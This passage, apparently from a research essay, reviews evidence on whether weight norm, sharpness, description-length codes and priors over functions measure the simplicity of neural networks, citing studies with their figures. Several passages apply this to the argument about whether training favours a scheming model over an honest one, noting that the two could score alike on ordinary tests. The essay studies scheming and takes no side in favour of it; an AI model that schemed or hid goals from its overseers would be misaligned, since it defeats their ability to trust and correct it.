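$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost} + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from the cloud, and the description length is the one derived above. A cloud that stays close to a guess made in advance can't have been fitted very closely to the quirks of the training set. With 50,000 examples and a description length of 5,000 nats, the gap between the two errors is at most about 22 percentage points.

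Neyshabur and colleagues use this kind of bound to argue that sharpness alone can't guarantee generalization and should be combined with weight norm. The description-length formula depends on how large the weights are relative to the noise they tolerate. If the weights tolerate noise of 0.5, the sender can specify them roughly when they are around 1, but still has a lot to specify when they are around 100.

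### How to make any minimum sharp

Flatness, like weight norm, can change when the function a network computes does not. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the function.

For example, suppose a single unit has incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$, and must output 1 when its input is 1. With a loss of $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, every positive pair with $ab=1$ has zero loss. The maximum curvature at such a point is $a^2+b^2$, which in this case equals the squared weight norm. It is 2 when both weights are 1, 100.01 when they are 10 and 0.1, and about a million when they are 1,000 and 0.001.

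Dinh and colleagues prove this for any minimum with non-zero curvature in a network with one hidden layer, and show that in deeper networks one can often raise the curvature in many directions at once. Other definitions of flatness fail too. Some researchers measure sharpness by the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. One can shrink a layer until it lies within that distance of zero, and enlarge the next layer to compensate. Setting the first layer to zero then stays within the fixed distance, so the minimum looks sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region makes all minima equally flat, because the region follows the endless curve of equivalent weights and so has infinite volume around every minimum.

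They add that more complicated changes to the coordinates of weight space could make almost any minimum flat or sharp. The description length of a noisy network doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same when we translate both $P$ and $Q$ into the new coordinates.

Rescaling the weights while keeping $P$ fixed does change the description length. In the one-unit example with $\sigma=1$, changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1, with the noise rescaled to match, adds about 50 nats. But the receiver only needs the function, so a sensible sender would undo the rescaling first. This suggests the same fix as for weight norm, which is to take the shortest description over all weights that compute the function. This is hard to do in practice because nobody knows how to find that shortest description for a large trained network.

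### Noise in proportion to the weights

Another reply is to change how we measure sharpness. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds noise to each weight in proportion to that weight's size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define the average version as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(w+\delta)\big] - L(w), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \rho^2 w_i^2),$$

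where $\rho$ sets the strength of the noise. There is also a version that takes the worst perturbation of a given relative size.

In the one-unit example, adding fixed noise of width 0.1 to each weight raises the loss by about 0.01 when both weights are 1, and by about 0.5 when they are 10 and 0.1. Noise equal to 10% of each weight raises it by about 0.01 in both cases. In general networks too, the effect of proportional noise stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the function unchanged. The rescaling multiplies the noise by the same factors as the weights, so the noisy networks compute the same functions as before.

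This covers neuron-by-neuron rescaling, which *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) named as an unsolved problem for flatness measures. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that it also covers the normalization layers in modern networks. It holds approximately for the smooth substitute for ReLU that many transformers use.

Hinton and van Camp had already suggested a separate $\sigma$ for each layer, since different layers can have very different scales. With a fitted $\sigma$ per layer, multiplying a whole layer's weights and noise by ten leaves every $\ln(\sigma/s)$ unchanged. Adaptive sharpness in effect gives each weight its own scale. But the measure then no longer depends on weight norm, so evidence that adaptive sharpness tracks simplicity wouldn't be evidence that weight norm does.

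Like weight norm, adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs, even though that scale doesn't affect the classifier's decisions. Dividing the outputs by their spread removes this dependence. Andriushchenko and colleagues also study a simple model in which they know what determines generalization. They find that different definitions of sharpness can show quite different trends in that model, and that the right definition depends on the data.

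### Sending the labels as the model learns

The noisy-weight code gives an upper limit on the bits a network needs, which can be very loose. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of two image collections to someone who already has the images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Without a model, each label takes 3.32 bits. Storing a network's million weights at 32 bits each would take about 200 times as many bits as sending all the CIFAR-10 labels that way.

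They then tried the noisy-weight code, usually called a variational code, and trained networks to make it as short as possible. They compared it with a sequential (or prequential) code, which never transmits the weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model. Both sides train the same network on those labels, the sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch, and both sides retrain on everything sent so far. At the end the receiver has all the labels and can also train the final network.

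| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Sequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

On MNIST, the sequential code is less than a fifth as long as the noisy-weight code, even though the networks used for the noisy-weight code were trained to minimize its length. The networks with the best noisy-weight codes were small and less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best of these classified 66.5% of new images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the network used in the sequential code.

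Blier and Ollivier don't know why the noisy-weight code does so badly. Gaussian priors of several widths gave similar results, so they doubt that the prior is to blame. Training may fail to find the best clouds, or independent Gaussian clouds may be too crude a description of which weights work. Even an exact Bayesian code, which would average over all possible weights, might be longer than the sequential one. In theory, the main codes for simple statistical models should have similar lengths on large datasets, but neural networks don't meet the theory's assumptions.

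No code can shorten random labels by much, because there are far fewer short messages than possible sets of labels. A network can memorize random labels perfectly, but sending that network takes about as many bits as sending the labels. Description length can therefore distinguish memorization from learning, which counting training errors can't do.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also derives a description length for the final model alone. It takes the total length of the sequential code and subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the labels if the receiver had the final model from the start. On a graph of the loss on each new example, the difference is the area between the curve and the final loss. If a network guesses at random for the first 1,000 labels and its loss then drops at once to 0.1 bits per label, the area is about 3,200 bits.

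If another training procedure reaches the same network but needs 2,000 examples, the area doubles. So this number measures how quickly a procedure learns as well as what it ends up with. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) notes that the sequential code is one way to compress the data and the model together, so its length is only an upper bound on their joint Kolmogorov complexity.

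### A direct contest with weight norm

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), Abudy, Well and colleagues compared description length with weight norm as training objectives on small artificial languages. In one language, every string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, and a network has to predict the next symbol. They started from networks that predict perfectly, then ran an evolutionary search that changed networks at random and kept those with the best combination of training loss and the penalty being tested.

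Their encoding writes each weight as a fraction, so a weight of 1/10 takes few bits, while the smaller weight 0.02234 takes many because it equals 1,117/50,000. The perfect network for the a's and b's takes 139 bits and has a squared weight norm of 15. The search with a description-length penalty ended with a network that matched both figures. With a penalty on the squared norm instead, the final network had a squared norm of 2.92 but took 600 bits, and its loss on test strings was 11% above the optimum.

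Here a smaller norm went with a longer description and worse predictions. The comparison was somewhat uneven, however, because the perfect network's description-length penalty is 139 and its norm penalty only 15, compared with a training loss of about 1,530 bits. A stronger norm penalty might have prevented some of the overfitting. When the search could change only the weights and not the architecture, the norm penalty did no harm on this language. It still did badly on a small fragment of English, where the test loss was 39% above the optimum, compared with less than 1% for description length.

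Another result reflects the code more than weight norm. Abudy and colleagues also trained perfect networks further by gradient descent. For the a's and b's, the description of the weights grew from 274 bits to about 5,600 with the norm penalty, but it grew almost as much with no penalty. Gradient descent had shifted the weights slightly, from simple fractions to decimals with many digits. The predictions barely changed, so a code that tolerates noise could have rounded most of those digits away.

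### Near-optimal codes for transformers

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Peter Shaw and colleagues prove that there is a code for transformers that works well, in a limiting sense, for every kind of regularity. Their transformer reads a program from a row of adjustable vectors placed in front of the input, while the other weights act as an interpreter. The code gives each such network a length equal to its program's length plus a constant. As the time and memory available to the transformer grow, the shortest total length for the network and the data approaches the best that any two-part code can achieve, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data.

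This guarantee is tighter than Musat's, which is only that a ratio approaches 1. But like Musat's, it covers only the shortest description, not the one that training finds.

Shaw and colleagues also show that a practical code can have this property. It is a noisy-weight code like Hinton and van Camp's, except that its prior is a mixture of Gaussians that adapts during training. If many weights cluster around a few values, the sender can describe each weight in few bits by naming its cluster, even if the values are large. The proof requires all layers to share the same weights, as in Musat's looped networks. If the layers have separate weights and the sender transmits each weight at a fixed precision, Shaw and colleagues' best bound grows with the size of the network, however short the program is.

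They tested the code on the parity of strings of zeros and ones. All the transformers got every training example right.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Description of the model (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The objective ranks the general solution far ahead, since its description is less than 1/3,000 as long. Yet gradient descent from random weights never came close to that solution, even though description length was part of what it was minimizing. One possible reason, seen in a simpler test with a two-layer network, is that the mixture of Gaussians had collapsed into a single hump and no longer rewarded clusters.

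This is a small experiment on a task known to be hard for transformers. It still poses a difficulty for the simplicity argument, which depends on training finding simple solutions even when developers don't explicitly seek them. Here the developers did explicitly seek one, and training failed to find it even though a very simple solution existed.

### Compressing language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measured how far they could compress Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to a coarse grid and recorded how few distinct values the grid could have before the loss rose by 0.5. A model that tolerates a coarser grid needs fewer bits per weight.

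Their theory also corrects the usual picture of flatness. With plenty of data, the number of directions in weight space with no curvature matters more than how gently the others curve. The training loss is a sum over $n$ examples, so the curvature $h$ in the cost formula grows in proportion to $n$. A direction with no curvature therefore adds nothing, while each direction with any curvature adds about $\tfrac12\ln n$ nats, which is 6.9 nats for a million examples. Making a curved direction ten times flatter saves only 1.15 nats.

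Real networks also have low-loss regions with more complicated shapes, which curvature doesn't capture. Urdshals and colleagues construct a two-part code that gives short descriptions to models that fill a large volume of weight space. The leading term of the code's length depends on the learning coefficient, which measures how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the loss tolerance is reduced. Over a large part of training, their estimates of this coefficient rose almost exactly linearly with the number of values needed on the grid, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 for the models they show.

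This agreement between two different measurements is good evidence that both measure a real property of the models. Both also rose during training, as the models learned more. That is compatible with a bias towards simplicity, which concerns the choice between models that perform equally well, but it means that longer training doesn't necessarily produce a simpler model.

The tolerance is rather generous for questions about goals. If the loss is in nats, an increase of 0.5 means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next tokens falls by about 40%. A goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations could change or disappear long before the loss rises that much.

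Fine-tuning may require a model to store very little new information. Urdshals and colleagues cite a finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, could reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task by adjusting only 200 numbers. At 32 bits each, those numbers take up 800 bytes. This finding fits Ebtekar and colleagues' relative measure of simplicity.

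### Weights, functions and learning processes

Anyone who cites one of these numbers as evidence of simplicity has to say what it is a property of.

| Number | What it describes | What can change it without changing the final function |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm, ordinary sharpness | One set of weights | Rescaling |
| Noisy-weight code length | One set of weights, given a prior | Rescaling, or a different prior |
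| Adaptive sharpness | One set of weights, apart from rescaling | Splitting a unit into two half-strength copies |
| Smallest norm | A function, given an architecture | Nothing |
| Shortest description | A function, given a code | Nothing |
| Sequential code length | A learning process and its data | Learning faster or slower |

The sequential length depends only on the predictions that the successive networks made on the training data. If these predictions were the same at every stage of two training runs, the runs would have the same sequential length, even if one ended with a schemer and the other with an honest model.

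The length of the shortest description could in principle distinguish the two models, since they behave differently in at least some situations. But researchers can only find upper limits on that length, and the limits from different codes differ widely. The two codes for the MNIST labels differ by about 18,000 bits, while pointing to entry 12,634 in Carlsmith's database of concepts takes about seven more bits than pointing to one of the first hundred.

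## Large studies of norm and flatness as predictors of generalization

Nobody can compute the length of a large network's shortest program, so researchers have tested weight norm and flatness against the generalization gap, which they can measure. The gap is how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. If simple networks generalize well, a number that tracks simplicity should be low when the gap is small. A generalization measure is a number computed from a trained network, without test data, to predict its gap.

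### Rank correlation

The usual score for a generalization measure is Kendall's rank correlation. Take every pair of trained networks and check whether the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A measure that orders every pair correctly scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a measure that orders every pair incorrectly scores −1. A score of 0.5 means 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

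A high score can be misleading, because a measure can earn one just by detecting depth if deeper networks generalize better in the experiment. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) calculated that a measure that detects only depth, and guesses at random between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362 in their experiment. That is better than most of the real measures they tabulate.

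Their remedy was to vary one training setting at a time. They computed $\tau$ within each small group of networks that differ only in, say, batch size, and averaged it over all such groups. They did the same for each of the other settings, then averaged the results:

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i,$$

where $\psi_i$ is the average correlation when only setting $i$ varies. The depth detector's score drops to 0.11, because it helps with only one setting out of seven.

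### Over 10,000 image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They tried three options each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer, so the main grid has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. Repeats of the grid, and a version on photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000.

Each run stopped when the training loss reached about 0.01. If every run had taken the same number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap.

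The study covered more than 40 measures, including these:

| Measure | Overall correlation | Averaged correlation | Pairs in the right order (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 54% |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 23% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 69% |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 74% |
| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 86% |

The spectral bound uses the product of the layers' spectral norms. Magnitude-aware sharpness depends on how large a worst-case change to the weights, relative to each weight's size, a network can take before its training error reaches 10%. The last row ranks the networks by their true gap after adding random noise of about two percentage points. Many of the networks have similar gaps, so this row shows roughly how hard they are to rank.

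Weight norm predicts the generalization gap barely better than chance. It correlates weakly and positively with the gap for five of the seven settings, but strongly and negatively (−0.516) for dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, and more of it nearly always narrowed the gap. Together, these results imply that the network with more dropout must have had the larger norm in about three quarters of the comparisons or more. One possible reason is that a network that must work with some units missing needs backups, which add to the norm without making the function more complicated.

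The spectral bound tended to rank networks in the wrong order, mostly because deeper networks had larger products of spectral norms but smaller generalization gaps. Path norm and magnitude-aware sharpness correlated positively with the gap for all seven settings. On the averaged score, magnitude-aware sharpness even scored higher than the noisy version of the true gap.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much information a measure adds about which of two networks has the smaller gap when up to two of their training settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.054 and weight norm scored 0.004. The true gap with noise of five percentage points added scored 0.050, so sharpness did well on this test and weight norm did poorly.

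Some of their measures combined the two by dividing the weight norm by the size of the perturbation the network can tolerate, as PAC-Bayes bounds suggest. Removing the norm from these made no significant difference.

They also measured how far the weights had moved from their random starting values. Networks that had moved further tended to have smaller generalization gaps, with an overall correlation of −0.263, and the correlation stayed negative among networks trained without weight decay. This goes against theories that predict better generalization from solutions close to the starting point. It is weak evidence about fine-tuning, though, because the starting weights there already encode most of what the model has learned.

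### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's results across settings. A measure that is right about six settings and consistently wrong about the seventh can have a good average, but a theory of generalization is flawed if it makes the wrong prediction whenever someone adds a layer. They argued that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, so they judged each measure by its worst result.

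For each comparison, they chose two configurations that differed in a single setting, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks with each configuration, using different random seeds, and counted how often the measure got the order wrong across the 100 possible pairings. They discarded comparisons where the difference in generalization gap was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

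Across more than 1.6 million pairs, each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it got the order wrong every time. All of them were poor at predicting the effects of changing depth and width. Norm-based measures were better than the others at predicting the effect of changing the learning rate. But some of them increased with the size of the training set, mostly in shallow, narrow networks, even though more data generally narrows the generalization gap.

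Judging a measure by its worst result is harsh, since one failure among thousands of comparisons is enough to rule it out. Dziugaite and colleagues treat such failures as a starting point for investigation, and they note that some measures did well on most comparisons. But a good average isn't enough for the simplicity argument either, because that argument depends on one particular comparison, between a schemer and an honest model. A measure that ranks 70% of other pairs correctly could still consistently get this one wrong.

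They also give an example of how a norm can predict generalization without affecting it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the smallest weight vector giving every training example a score of at least 1. If the two classes are far apart, a small vector is enough, and the classifier also tends to make few mistakes on new data. A theorem even bounds its error in terms of the norm. Yet doubling the weights after training doesn't change any of its decisions. The norm is low because the data are easy to separate, so it is evidence about the problem as much as about the classifier.

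### Flatness in larger networks

Sharpness was the most promising measure in the 2019 study, but that study used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness, the version that rescaling can't change, on more modern networks. They first measured it in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The models' test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on the variant of adaptive sharpness.

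They next looked at 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness didn't predict which versions had the lowest error on ordinary test photographs. The flatter versions did consistently worse on unusual images, such as sketches.

The learning rate seems to explain this. A high learning rate tends to produce flatter solutions. When a network trains from scratch, a high rate often also helps it generalize. In fine-tuning, a high rate can damage the pretrained features that help the model with unfamiliar images. Sharpness tracks the learning rate in both cases, so whether low sharpness predicts good performance depends on whether a high learning rate is good for the task.

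Sharpness has its clearest meaning at a minimum, but the weights of ImageNet models may not be at one, since these models don't fit their training data perfectly. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same kind of data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter networks had lower test error. But across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68, so the flatter ones usually did worse.

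They also give a reason to trust the earlier positive results less. Studies of sharpness commonly vary the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, all of which change the amount of random noise in training. If sharpness responds to that noise, then its success at predicting generalization across several of these settings is partly the same result counted several times.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that the problem lies in how others have measured sharpness. They consider the curvatures $\lambda_i$ of the loss in different directions for a single layer, and measure how unevenly these are distributed:

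$$\text{Rényi sharpness} = -\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is an adjustable constant. This is lowest when the curvature is the same in every direction. They report a strong and consistent correlation with generalization. But even if that holds up widely, it wouldn't do much for flatness as a proxy for simplicity. Making the loss ten times as curved in every direction leaves Rényi sharpness unchanged, because the formula divides by the total. The same change makes the noisy-weight description of the network longer, because that depends on how much curvature there is.

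*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tests $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}C)$ as a predictor of the generalization gap in more than 5,000 networks, covering 12 architectures and four datasets. Here $H$ is the curvature of the loss and $C$ describes how much the gradient varies between examples. The measure roughly counts the parameters that the data determine. It correlated well with the gap in networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that training hardly changes its internal features and it behaves almost like a linear model. The correlation disappeared away from this regime, as the paper's theory predicts. A model that acquires a goal during training has presumably learned new features, so it would fall outside the range where the measure works.

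### Small changes to the training recipe

Path norm predicted generalization fairly well in 2019, and rescaling a network's units doesn't affect it. But Zhang and Louis (2025) show in *Position* that it can still change easily. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 small pictures of clothing. Test error falls as the training set grows, so a good measure should fall too.

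With SGD plus momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell fairly steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was back up to between 100,000 and a million for small training sets, and fell about ten-thousandfold as the training set grew. The test error barely differed between the three recipes.

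Another test made the task harder by mislabeling a growing share of the training images. As that share grew, the path norm rose at some Adam learning rates and fell at others.

The path norm also kept changing after a network classified every training image correctly. It slowly declined under SGD but rose from about 0.01 to 1 under Adam at the same learning rate. Zhang and Louis suggest that the network keeps scaling up its outputs after fitting the data, and that Adam promotes this more than SGD does.

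The paper compares this with linear regression, where the answer can be derived. Suppose training picks the solution with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, $\|w\|_p = \left(\sum_i |w_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$, with $1 < p \le 2$. The $\ell_r$ norm of that solution then keeps changing with more data when $r < 2(p-1)$ but levels off when $r > 2(p-1)$. The same norm can therefore behave differently depending on which norm the training method implicitly minimizes. Changing the optimizer may have a similar effect in a deep network.

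When normalization cancels the scale of a network's weights, an ordinary run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay provably has an exact counterpart in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes over time. The two networks compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second can grow arbitrarily large. A difference in their weight norms therefore can't reflect a difference in simplicity.

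Zhang and Louis consider the objection that a measure ought to respond to the choice of optimizer, because optimizers affect what a network learns. They agree that it should respond when the function changes, but they criticize measures that swing widely while test error and predictions stay about the same. The objection is stronger for the simplicity argument than in their setting, because that argument is about models that perform equally well but differ in some hidden way, which equal test error doesn't rule out. Still, it is hard to believe that switching from SGD to Adam makes a clothing classifier a million times simpler, and the exactly matched runs have no hidden difference for the norm to measure.

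A PAC-Bayes measure that combines norm and flatness was much steadier when the training recipe changed. But it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the networks made far more errors on the photographs. A bound based on functions instead of individual weights tracked the difficulty of the data much better.

### Norm and flatness as a pair

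Combining norm and flatness in a single formula may throw away information, since nobody knows the right formula. Cheng and colleagues instead compare networks in pairs. If one network has both a lower norm and lower sharpness than the other, they predict that it has the smaller generalization gap. If the two measures disagree, they make no prediction. Their score is the share of predictions that are wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. They also score each measure on its own, over all pairs.

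They test several kinds of sharpness. The figures below are for sharpness measured with random noise of about 50% of each weight's size, which usually worked much better than curvature at a single point. In ResNet18 networks without normalization, for example, pairing weight norm with this large-scale sharpness instead of curvature cut the errors from 49.5% to 3.4%.

| Networks | Weight norm alone | Weight norm and sharpness | Function norm alone | Function norm and sharpness |
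|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.0% | 3.0% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without normalization | 36.4% | 3.4% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| Three normalized architectures, two datasets | 15.9% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 3.0% |
| Two architectures, each with and without normalization | 39.4% | 29.9% | 12.0% | 2.1% |

Weight norm does well in the first row, where all 30 networks had the same architecture and optimizer but differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. Weight norm alone ordered 86% of the pairs correctly, and it was almost always right when sharpness agreed with it. On its own, it did slightly better among wide ResNets with normalization (88.8% correct) and vision transformers (87.0%).

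Using both measures does give more information than using either alone, but part of the improvement from 14.0% to 3.0% comes from making no prediction for the harder pairs of networks, so the 3.0% doesn't cover every pair. Sharpness alone was wrong on 13.3% of the pairs. If two measures with error rates of 14.0% and 13.3% made their mistakes independently, they would both be wrong in only about 2.4% of the cases where they agreed.

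Weight norm predicts generalization much less well on the mixed collection in the last row. The main reason seems to be normalization, because the predictions worsen far less for the three normalized architectures in the row above, even though those include networks trained on a different dataset. This fits Kosson and colleagues' finding that the norm of a normalized layer settles at a level that depends on the training settings and the layer's size. The same norm needn't mean the same thing in a network without normalization.

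Function norm holds up better in the mixed collection, as one might expect, since it depends only on the network's outputs. But it may predict the generalization gap partly by measuring confidence, which has little to do with simplicity. Cheng and colleagues define the gap as test loss minus training loss. Doubling all of a classifier's scores leaves its decisions unchanged but roughly doubles both the function norm and the loss on each confident mistake. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting errors instead of loss.

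Function norm can also fail. In wide ResNets without normalization, 31.3% of the predictions from function norm paired with large-scale sharpness were wrong, and no other pair of measures predicted well either.

### Regularizers and explanations

Weight decay often improves generalization, but Cheng and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean networks with smaller norms generalize better. A quantity is a good regularizer if penalizing it during training leads to better networks, and a good explanation if networks with lower values of it consistently generalize better. They expect a good explanation to make a promising regularizer, but the converse doesn't always hold.

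The correlations that Jiang and colleagues report for the 2019 grid imply that, among networks that differed only in weight decay, the one with more decay had the smaller generalization gap in about 87% of pairs. The one with the smaller weight norm had the smaller gap in only about 56%. For both figures to be right, the network with more decay must have ended up with the larger norm in at least 30% of the pairs.

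Part of this may be due to how they measured the norm. They first merged each normalization layer into the neighbouring weights, so the norm they report isn't quite the one that weight decay penalizes. Even so, the strength of the decay predicted the generalization gap far better than the norm did. This is what we would expect if decay helps mainly by changing the effective learning rate and the noise in training, as D'Angelo and colleagues concluded.

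A developer trains one architecture with one recipe, and inductive bias affects which of the possible networks training produces. The simplicity argument therefore doesn't need weight norm to explain generalization across every architecture, and the 14.0% error rate for ResNet18 is more relevant to it than the 39.4% on mixed architectures. But those ResNets still came from different recipes. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the norm and the generalization gap, so the norm might predict the gap only because it reflects these settings. A fairer test would vary only the random seed.

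### From the gap to simplicity and goals

Getting from these correlations to a conclusion about scheming takes two more steps. One is to infer from a small generalization gap that the network is simple. Theorems based on description length show that a network that fits enough data and has a short description probably has a small gap, but they don't show that a network with a long description has a large one. Weight norm could therefore track program length very well and still rank gaps badly. It could also rank gaps well for reasons unrelated to program length, such as the learning rate.

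The step would be valid if simplicity caused most of the variation in generalization gap among the networks in a study, and if the measure predicted the gap because it tracked simplicity. No study here establishes either condition. A more direct test is to train networks on tasks whose shortest programs are roughly known. With the architecture and recipe fixed, one could check whether the norm ranks the resulting functions correctly, then lower the norm and see whether training switches to functions with shorter programs.

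The other step goes from a simple network to a simple goal, and the generalization gap provides no evidence about it. Researchers normally take test data from the same source as the training data. A schemer and an honest model would do equally well on both, so even a perfect predictor of the gap would give them the same score. Testing a measure for this purpose requires networks that come from the same training recipe and perform equally well on ordinary data, but follow different rules that make them behave differently on other data. It also requires knowing, independently of the measure, which rule is simpler.

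One experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues comes close. It used 50 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random seed and did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. They were then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs meant to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows if it reuses the same words. On one part of HANS, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, so they had learned different rules.

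Sharpness was almost no help in telling which rule each copy had learned. Its correlation with the error rate never exceeded 0.04 and was sometimes slightly negative. The experiment doesn't settle which rule is simpler, although the shortcut looks simpler when stated in words. It also didn't include weight norm, which for fine-tuned models would probably have to mean the size of the change from the pretrained weights.

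## How much of weight space simple functions occupy

Vladimir Nesov argued against Vendrov that simple functions fill more of weight space than complicated ones. If he is right, training could produce simple functions without favouring small weights, and weight norm matters to the simplicity argument only as far as it tracks the share of weight space that a function fills.

### The prior over functions

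The prior over functions is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute a given function $f$:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbf{1}[\text{the weights } \theta \text{ compute } f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is usually the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting weights. The bracket equals 1 if the weights compute $f$ and 0 if they don't, so the integral is the share of weight space that computes $f$.

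Researchers estimate how much of weight space a function occupies by sampling many networks with random weights and counting how many compute that function. Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, make the counting manageable. A Boolean function of seven inputs gives an output for each of 128 combinations of input values, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. If they were all equally likely, 100 million random networks would almost certainly compute 100 million different functions, but in practice some functions appear repeatedly.

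*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that, for ReLU networks on this task, the probabilities stay below a limit that falls exponentially with complexity:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. If $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, much as in Solomonoff's universal prior. (Musat's negative result on random weights covers only looped transformers that grow without limit, so it doesn't conflict with this.)

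The bound implies that a complicated function can't occupy much of weight space, but it doesn't imply that every simple function occupies a large share. Nesov's argument needs more than this bound to favour one simple function over another.

### Stand-ins for program length

Lempel-Ziv complexity is the usual stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. An algorithm reads the function's outputs in a fixed order and builds a dictionary of the patterns it finds. A repetitive list needs only a small dictionary. But this method misses other kinds of regularity. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, yet their Lempel-Ziv complexity is about as high as that of random digits.

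In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues add two measures of complexity for functions with continuous inputs. For the first, they evaluate a network on a grid of points and write the result as a sum of waves. The function counts as more complex when high frequencies make up more of the sum. The second does the same with polynomials of increasing order instead of waves. All three measures agreed closely on random networks.

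Smoothness and compressibility don't always agree as measures of simplicity. A triangle wave with a thousand teeth compresses well because it repeats, but it has a very high frequency. If random networks favour functions that are both smooth and compressible, we can't tell from this which property matters.

### From order to chaos

In early work on the prior, researchers could not change a network's bias toward simplicity by much, so some other property of networks might have explained why they generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to change this bias using networks of tanh units, which squeeze their total input into the range from −1 to 1. When the weights are small, the network is in the ordered regime, where each layer brings different inputs closer together and the network tends to treat them alike. When the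 weights are large, it is in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated answers.

Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and learned Boolean functions of seven inputs. The starting weights came from a Gaussian whose width $\sigma_w$ ranged from 1 to 8. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it classified them all correctly, and was then tested on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the other 64.

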